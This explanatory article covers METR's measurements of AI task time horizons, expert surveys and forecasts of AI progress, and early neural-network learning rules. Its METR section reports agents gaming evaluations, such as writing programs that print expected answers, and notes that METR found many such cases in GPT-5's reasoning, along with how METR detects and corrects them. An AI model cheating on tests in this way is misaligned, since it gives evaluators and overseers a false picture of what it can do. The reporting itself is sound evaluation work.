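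| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −3 | 14% |

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope times *n* must equal ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving two hours 2.31 times gives the agent an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes. GPT-5's original results were similar, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

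The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

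### From seven months to four

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 models released since 2019. The 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months and was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. If the trend continued, it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR revised the measurement in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The new set had 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the horizon now doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months. The yearly growth is 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days):

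| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

Much of the difference between the seven-month and four-month doubling times comes from the choice of period. When METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, the doubling time for the whole series was 196 days whether it used the old or the new tasks for later models. The new tasks changed the recent trend more, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The growth since 2023 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 5- to 11-fold a year.

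Increasing a task's length by the same factor may not increase its difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

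This probably explains some of the very fast growth in 2024, when the leading models crossed that range. It cannot explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every four months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, estimates growth at about tenfold a year but predicts it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. After that, developers could no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets. Scores on Epoch's index show no such slowdown so far.

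### Running out of hard tasks

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, which, as Lee explains, made it difficult to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

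Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, with a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. So the chart could show that a new model was at least about as good as Mythos Preview, but not how much better it was.

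Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent might get a task marked as correct without doing it, for example by writing a program that prints the expected answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, and people then review these and correct the scores. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating.

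Even a modest number of false successes can substantially lower a time horizon near the top of the range. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and METR finds that one in six of those passes was a cheat. The success rate falls to 50%. With a slope of 0.6, the time horizon falls from about 26 hours to 16.

Some evidence from outside the task set suggests that AI can complete tasks much longer than 16 hours. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented a project by METR and Epoch AI as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Success on some tasks doesn't establish a time horizon of weeks, because a time horizon requires a success rate over a whole range of tasks.

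### What METR measures now

METR published a broader set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

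Models were still improving exponentially in some abilities, but they were weaker on tasks where judgement mattered. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The designs are getting better, though. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently clear that bar without being good enough for METR to use. The grades also rank the designs without measuring how much better one is than another, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without a clear answer to remain hard to establish.

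The update is therefore less simple than the original chart. The original showed task length in hours doubling over time along a single line, which was easy to extrapolate, but it covered only work that a computer could grade.

### Whether half is good enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability is the central weakness of generative AI and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. Mythos Preview may have exhausted METR's tasks at that level, but it would have plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success.

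This objection is serious because the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. The agent in the example above has a two-hour horizon at 50%, but its horizon would be 4 minutes at 95% and about 36 seconds at 99%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an even wider gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its original horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Its 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was two minutes longer.

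METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar over longer periods, even though the 80% horizons are much shorter, and it expects the same at higher success rates. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon supports this. It was about four hours, nine times Opus 4.5's original figure from a few months earlier, though the new task set may account for part of the increase.

To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, and even a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. That is a good reason not to publish the figure, but it leaves Marcus's question about very high reliability unanswered. How much such reliability matters depends on the work. A programmer can easily discard a failed attempt if tests reveal the failure, but an undetected error in a payment system may cost more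 than the agent saved.

Marcus also points out that the tasks cover software development, not intelligence in general. METR agrees that the horizon does not apply to all intellectual work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

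The largest dispute is about whether we can infer much about actual jobs from the time horizon. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real ones, all of which METR had acknowledged. Agents work alone, seldom have to conserve limited resources and rarely make mistakes that have serious consequences. Automatic scoring also favours tasks that need little judgement.

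Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Data from AI companies now allow a more direct comparison of benchmark estimates with performance on internal tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

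Naam extrapolated those benchmark estimates from scores on Epoch's index, using the rule of about five points per doubling. The rule is based on models that METR had measured, and it may not hold for stronger ones.

Part of the gap also comes from whose completion times are used. When METR tested agents on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents performed about as well as their horizons predicted when METR used the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, this difference could reduce the gap from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold.

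An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If ambiguous instructions or broken tools make 10% of tasks impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If they make 25% impossible, no agent can reach 80%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for this problem and reports that the conclusions change little.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, AI's performance on real work would lag its benchmark performance by less than two years. If the gap is widening, AI is also improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

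OpenAI's *Research acceleration* makes a rough check possible. It gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each group:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
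| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. So Naam may be right about reliable performance but wrong to conclude that progress on real work is slow. But two points per curve are very little evidence, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

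The tasks may also have changed. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users, and a single time horizon for AI research hides most of that variation.

### How long the tasks really take

Long tasks are expensive to time, because METR has to pay a skilled person for a day or more per attempt, and many attempts fail. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 set and used estimates for the rest. Witkin also considers the people METR timed a small and biased sample.

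ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's method also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

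The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves because an error that changes all task lengths by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon simply doubles. An error that gets larger with task length would affect the growth rate. For instance, if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

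### Whether growth has begun to level off

Exponential growth in task length must eventually slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed.

Later models fit this S-curve badly. If the curve describes hours, its inflection point is at half its final height. GPT-5.2, the best 2025 model METR had measured, had a horizon of about six hours, so a curve that had already passed its inflection point would level off at 12 hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 soon afterwards. Both measurements are imprecise, but METR's November update also found some abilities still growing exponentially, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves found faster progress with reasoning models.

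An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the final height the curve has reached. If task length were going to level off at 100 hours, growth at 5 hours would be only 5% slower than at the start. METR's uncertainty about the doubling time since 2023 is about 20% in either direction, so METR could not detect such a ceiling until models came much closer to it. METR avoids fitting S-curves because small changes in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

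## How experts have judged progress and predicted its course

METR can measure a time horizon only for work that it can time and score. Since the 1960s, governments and researchers have asked experts to judge the rest. Experts have also made predictions, some precise enough to check. The field's founders were decades too early in predicting when machines would match people. Most recent forecasters have underestimated what models would do within a few years.

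### Two official reviews

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, according to the letter that opens ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). Government agencies were paying for research on translating Russian science by machine, and the committee examined whether they needed it, looking at the supply of human translators, the cost of their work and the quality of the machines' output. Hutchins (1996) counts 34 pages of text and 90 of appendices in the report. One appendix, an evaluation by John Carroll, had as much impact as the report itself. Carroll had readers rate sentences from human and machine translations for how intelligible they were and how much of the original meaning they kept, and the machine translations scored clearly worse.

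The ALPAC committee concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human help, and that nobody would do so soon. Machines did not reliably save money either. According to Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, human translation was cheaper if more than 20 people would read a document, presumably because every reader loses time on a bad translation. The committee admitted that it could not estimate the cost of having people correct the machines' output. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and that only a few American institutions still had projects.

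ALPAC was right about the near future. Machine translation of general text became widely useful only in the 2000s, when programs learned from large collections of existing translations, and neural networks improved it greatly from about 2016. The committee did not try to forecast that far ahead. It also recommended more research on language and computers, so the long funding cuts that followed went further than it had advised.

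Britain's review rested on thinner evidence. The Science Research Council, which funded most scientific research at British universities, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to review the field. *Artificial Intelligence* gives a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and discussion with researchers. It divides the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle area of robots and other general-purpose systems that was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill considered the middle area a failure. Programs that worked on toy problems broke down on larger ones because the number of possibilities multiplied with each step, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion.

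In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, the council printed Lighthill's survey alongside comments from four researchers, including Donald Michie, who worked on AI in Edinburgh. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy points out that Lighthill names many authors but cites no specific papers. He also objects that Lighthill's three categories leave out AI researchers' main work, the study of problem-solving in its own right.

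Lighthill was right that results had fallen far short of promises and that the combinatorial explosion was a serious obstacle. But faster computers let chess programs overcome it, and later programs such as AlphaGo learned which possibilities to ignore. His judgment of general-purpose systems has proved the least accurate, since one design, the transformer, now underlies systems that translate, write programs and prove theorems.

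### What Turing, Simon and Newell expected

Turing's best-known prediction is specific enough to test. He thought that by about 2000, a computer with storage for a billion binary digits would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying it after five minutes. To meet that standard, the machine had to fool at least 30% of questioners.

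No program met Turing's prediction by 2000. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd answers and poor English. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much more convincing test in 2025. Their participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine, and picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Turing's date was therefore 14 years too early if Eugene Goostman counts, and about 25 years too early if it doesn't. His estimate of storage was also too low. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 2,800 times as much as he allowed.

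Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon (1998) recalled that they announced them at an operations research meeting in 1957 and published them the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) quotes the list:

| Prediction | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating |
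| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 beyond reasonable dispute |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs | Not yet |

The prediction about a theorem has the widest range of dates on which it could be said to have come true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had designed the proof themselves. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that several good mathematicians had failed to solve, but the problem was not famous. The hundreds of results in autumn 2026 clearly meet the requirement of importance, though a strict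 reader of the word "discover" could object that people had posed most of those problems too.

Simon and Newell's prediction about music was almost true when they made it. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and they mentioned a competent judge who found the results aesthetically interesting. But they did not specify how many critics had to agree. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining those terms.

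Simon and Newell based the dates they predicted on recent successes and the pace of research at the time. ALPAC complained that early demonstrations of machine translation, which used simple, selected sentences, had also been misleadingly encouraging.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors said it was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and many people came to cite this as a reason to ignore experts.

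That second finding was a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace noticed that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that described how a person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options, and they agreed that they had misread it. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, researchers working on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. The error does not affect the result about 15 to 25 years, but people who publish a date may be unusual in other ways, and a survey can reach people who would never publish one.

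### Surveys of researchers

In one of the first surveys, taken in 1972 and published the following year, Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Most answers were split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013:

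| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

The median answer across all respondents was 2040, ten years earlier than for the most-cited authors. People at the conferences on general AI gave 72 of the 170 answers because they were the most willing to reply, and they expected it soonest.

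AI Impacts has run the longest series of expert surveys with nearly unchanged questions (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It writes to everyone who published at leading AI conferences and asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Others give the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, which tends to produce later forecasts. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and report when the average reaches 50%. They use the same method to forecast when machines could take over every occupation.

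| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The date experts forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the first report on the 2023 survey, calls that survey the largest of its kind. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so the two samples differ somewhat.

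The newest round came out in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the expected wait for HLMI has fallen from 45 years to 18 since 2016.

### Every task and every occupation

The last two columns of that table should be almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. Yet the dates for occupations are 56 to 104 years later than those for tasks.

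AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. In the published version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and colleagues likewise describe occupations "becoming fully automatable", not automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the difference between the two groups' answers to deployment taking longer than developing the capability, but that explanation doesn't fit because the survey didn't ask when machines would actually replace workers.

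The gap more likely comes from what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups. It asked the group with the occupations question about particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had them think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably choose a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts considers the reason for the gap unclear.

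Most respondents presumably had not worked out a date beforehand, and the question's wording partly determined the one they gave. That makes 2042 a poor basis for planning. The fall from 2061 is more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant and the forecast dates for both milestones have moved earlier since 2022.

### Who answers

When a survey has a response rate of 10%, its results leave out the views of nine in ten of the researchers invited. In 2023 AI Impacts checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, and found that most had responded at similar rates. Such a check can only compare traits known for everyone invited, such as where they work, so it can't show whether the people who didn't respond had different opinions about AI.

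The survey's invitation list also has gaps. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. These researchers have seen the strongest models, so including more of them would probably make the survey's predicted dates earlier, but it would also add more people with money at stake.

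*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff who responded to a company poll expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, both polled in August 2026. In a September poll of 7,613 adults, the public figure had risen to 44%.

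The two groups agreed much more about the present. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each believed that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Around 90% of staff and 38% of the public said it would be able to do so in 2027. The groups therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Staff see how fast unreleased models improve, but their company's value also depends on high expectations, and the poll cannot separate the effects of these two influences on their answers.

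The Forecasting Research Institute tries to reduce such problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its panel includes scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the round of April and May 2026, which asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's definition has these conditions:

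- The system is commercially available.
- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It can do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Headlines tend to omit this condition. Without it, the experts' chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

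This result is strange next to the AI Impacts survey. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should come later than the panel's AGI. Yet machine learning researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, and they answered more than a year before the panel did. Differences between the samples may explain part of the discrepancy. The panel's question also requires most panellists to agree, which could take years after the technology exists. Questions about what other panellists will say are easy to misread, and the institute had to correct an earlier post about the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error of this kind.

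A looser definition of AGI produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by Cybernews in which 22% of 103 AI researchers said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews required only that a system do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but a sampling error of eight or ten percentage points cannot explain a difference of decades.

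Surveys measure what a group expects and how much its members disagree. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts on the institute's panel, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The accuracy of those forecasts can be judged only once the outcomes are known.

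### Forecasts that events have tested

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best benchmark scores in June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* compares them with what happened:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
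| Recognising deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.1% |

The forecasts were far too low for mathematics, somewhat low for generalknowledge and slightly high for images. When the forecasters made their predictions, the best score on the MATH benchmark was about 7%. That was on the flat bottom of the S-curve, so simply extending past results was bound to miss the steep rise that followed.

AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was an even bigger surprise. In their argument about abrupt progress, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he considered it about twice as likely, but a factor of two is modest for such a large disagreement. The models failed the sixth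 problem, traditionally the hardest. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

Superforecasters did worse than subject experts at predicting that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. The superforecasters put the chance of gold at 2.3%, and the subject experts put it at 8.6%. The two groups did equally well across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including ones on climate, nuclear war and pandemics, so a good general record evidently does not guarantee good forecasts about AI.

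In 2025 the institute's median panellist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast implied only about a 7% chance of success by that date, although the proof doesn't make the forecast wrong.

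Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores a wider set of forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd admits that his own forecasts were also too slow.

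At least one well-known forecast from outside the companies predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two and a half years. In February 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%, a rate at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. This error is much smaller than the errors in the olympiad forecasts.

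How accurately people forecast the next year may be a poor guide to who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that both groups had forecast 2025 about equally well. Someone who expects benchmark scores to rise rapidly may still expect real work to take decades to automate.

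Forecasts of time horizons went out of date fastest. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon then doubled every seven months, it would pass 30 hours by December, and at the faster rate since 2023 it would reach about 60. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR's original tasks soon became too easy to measure horizons that long, so neither forecast can be properly scored.

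In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, experts expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes according to the institute and about four hours according to other reports.

Forecasters have moved their expected dates for AGI both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows the same individuals over time, so the shifts it shows can't come from a change in who is forecasting. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI. Mother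 Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear such an outcome, most think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

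## Early neural network papers whose ideas returned

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, and the core methods for training them date from 1958 to 1989. Some of these methods reached today's researchers through people who read one another's work, while others were nearly forgotten and had to be reinvented.

A link between an early paper and a later one counts here as documented influence if a citation, interview or similar record shows that the later researchers used the earlier work. It counts as independent rediscovery if they found the same method without knowing about the earlier work, and as mere resemblance if the methods look alike but work differently and have no known historical connection.

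### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted to explain how a brain could learn to recognise things, and he called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" (Rosenblatt, 1962). In *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he described sensory units that respond to light, association units that each combine signals from randomly chosen sensory units, and response units that give the answer. A unit fires if the signals it receives reach a threshold. In this version, learning strengthened whichever association units were active, so the same picture would tend to produce the same response again.

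The better-known learning rule, from 1960, relies on mistakes. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, explain how it works. A response unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If it should have been +1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights, and if it should have been −1, it subtracts them. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the right answer is +1:

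| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| After | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

The second weight stays the same because its input was 0.

This rule will find weights that get every training example right after a limited number of corrections, if such weights exist. Otherwise, it keeps changing the weights indefinitely. With two on-off inputs, suitable weights exist for 14 of the 16 possible logic functions. The exceptions are XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on, and its opposite.

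More layers remove this limit, but Rosenblatt could reliably train only the last layer and kept the random connections before that layer fixed. In 1962 he tried to send error signals back to the association units and called this a "back-propagating" procedure. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, the procedure relied on rules of thumb and became unstable unless the earlier layer changed slowly.

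The perceptron returned as the multilayer network in which every layer learns. The influence is documented, since David Rumelhart, who helped to popularise modern backpropagation in 1986, said in an interview that he knew of Rosenblatt's attempt to train such a network and had looked for a more principled way to do it. Today's random feature models resemble Rosenblatt's fixed random layer, but they grew out of separate work in statistics.

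### Widrow and Hoff's error-correction rule

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff independently developed a similar machine, Adaline, in 1959. It was about the size of a lunch pail. An operator entered a pattern on a 4×4 grid of switches, read the error from a meter and adjusted 17 weights by hand, one for each switch and one for the threshold.

The perceptron rule checks only whether the final answer is right. Widrow and Hoff compared the desired answer with the weighted sum itself, which also shows how large the error is:

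Change in weight = rate × (desired answer − weighted sum) × input

Suppose the inputs are +1, −1 and +1, and the weights are 0, 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is −0.5, so if the desired answer is +1, the error is 1.5. With a learning rate of one third, each weight moves by 0.5 in the direction of its input's sign. The new weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the weighted sum is now 1.

*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) described a form of stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains today's networks. Gradient descent finds the slope for each weight, which is how quickly the error changes as that weight changes, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. "Stochastic" means that each step uses only one or a few examples. The paper showed that the slope of the squared error for each weight is −2 × error × input, so one meter reading was enough for all 17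 weights.

Widrow and Hoff also tested how many examples a machine needs. They trained ten weights on ten noisy 3×3 images of letters, repeated this with three other sets of ten, and checked each result on all 100 images. The machine made between 19 and 28 errors, compared with 12 after training on the full set. They concluded that a machine needs several times as many examples as it has inputs. Modern networks often have far more weights than this rule would allow.

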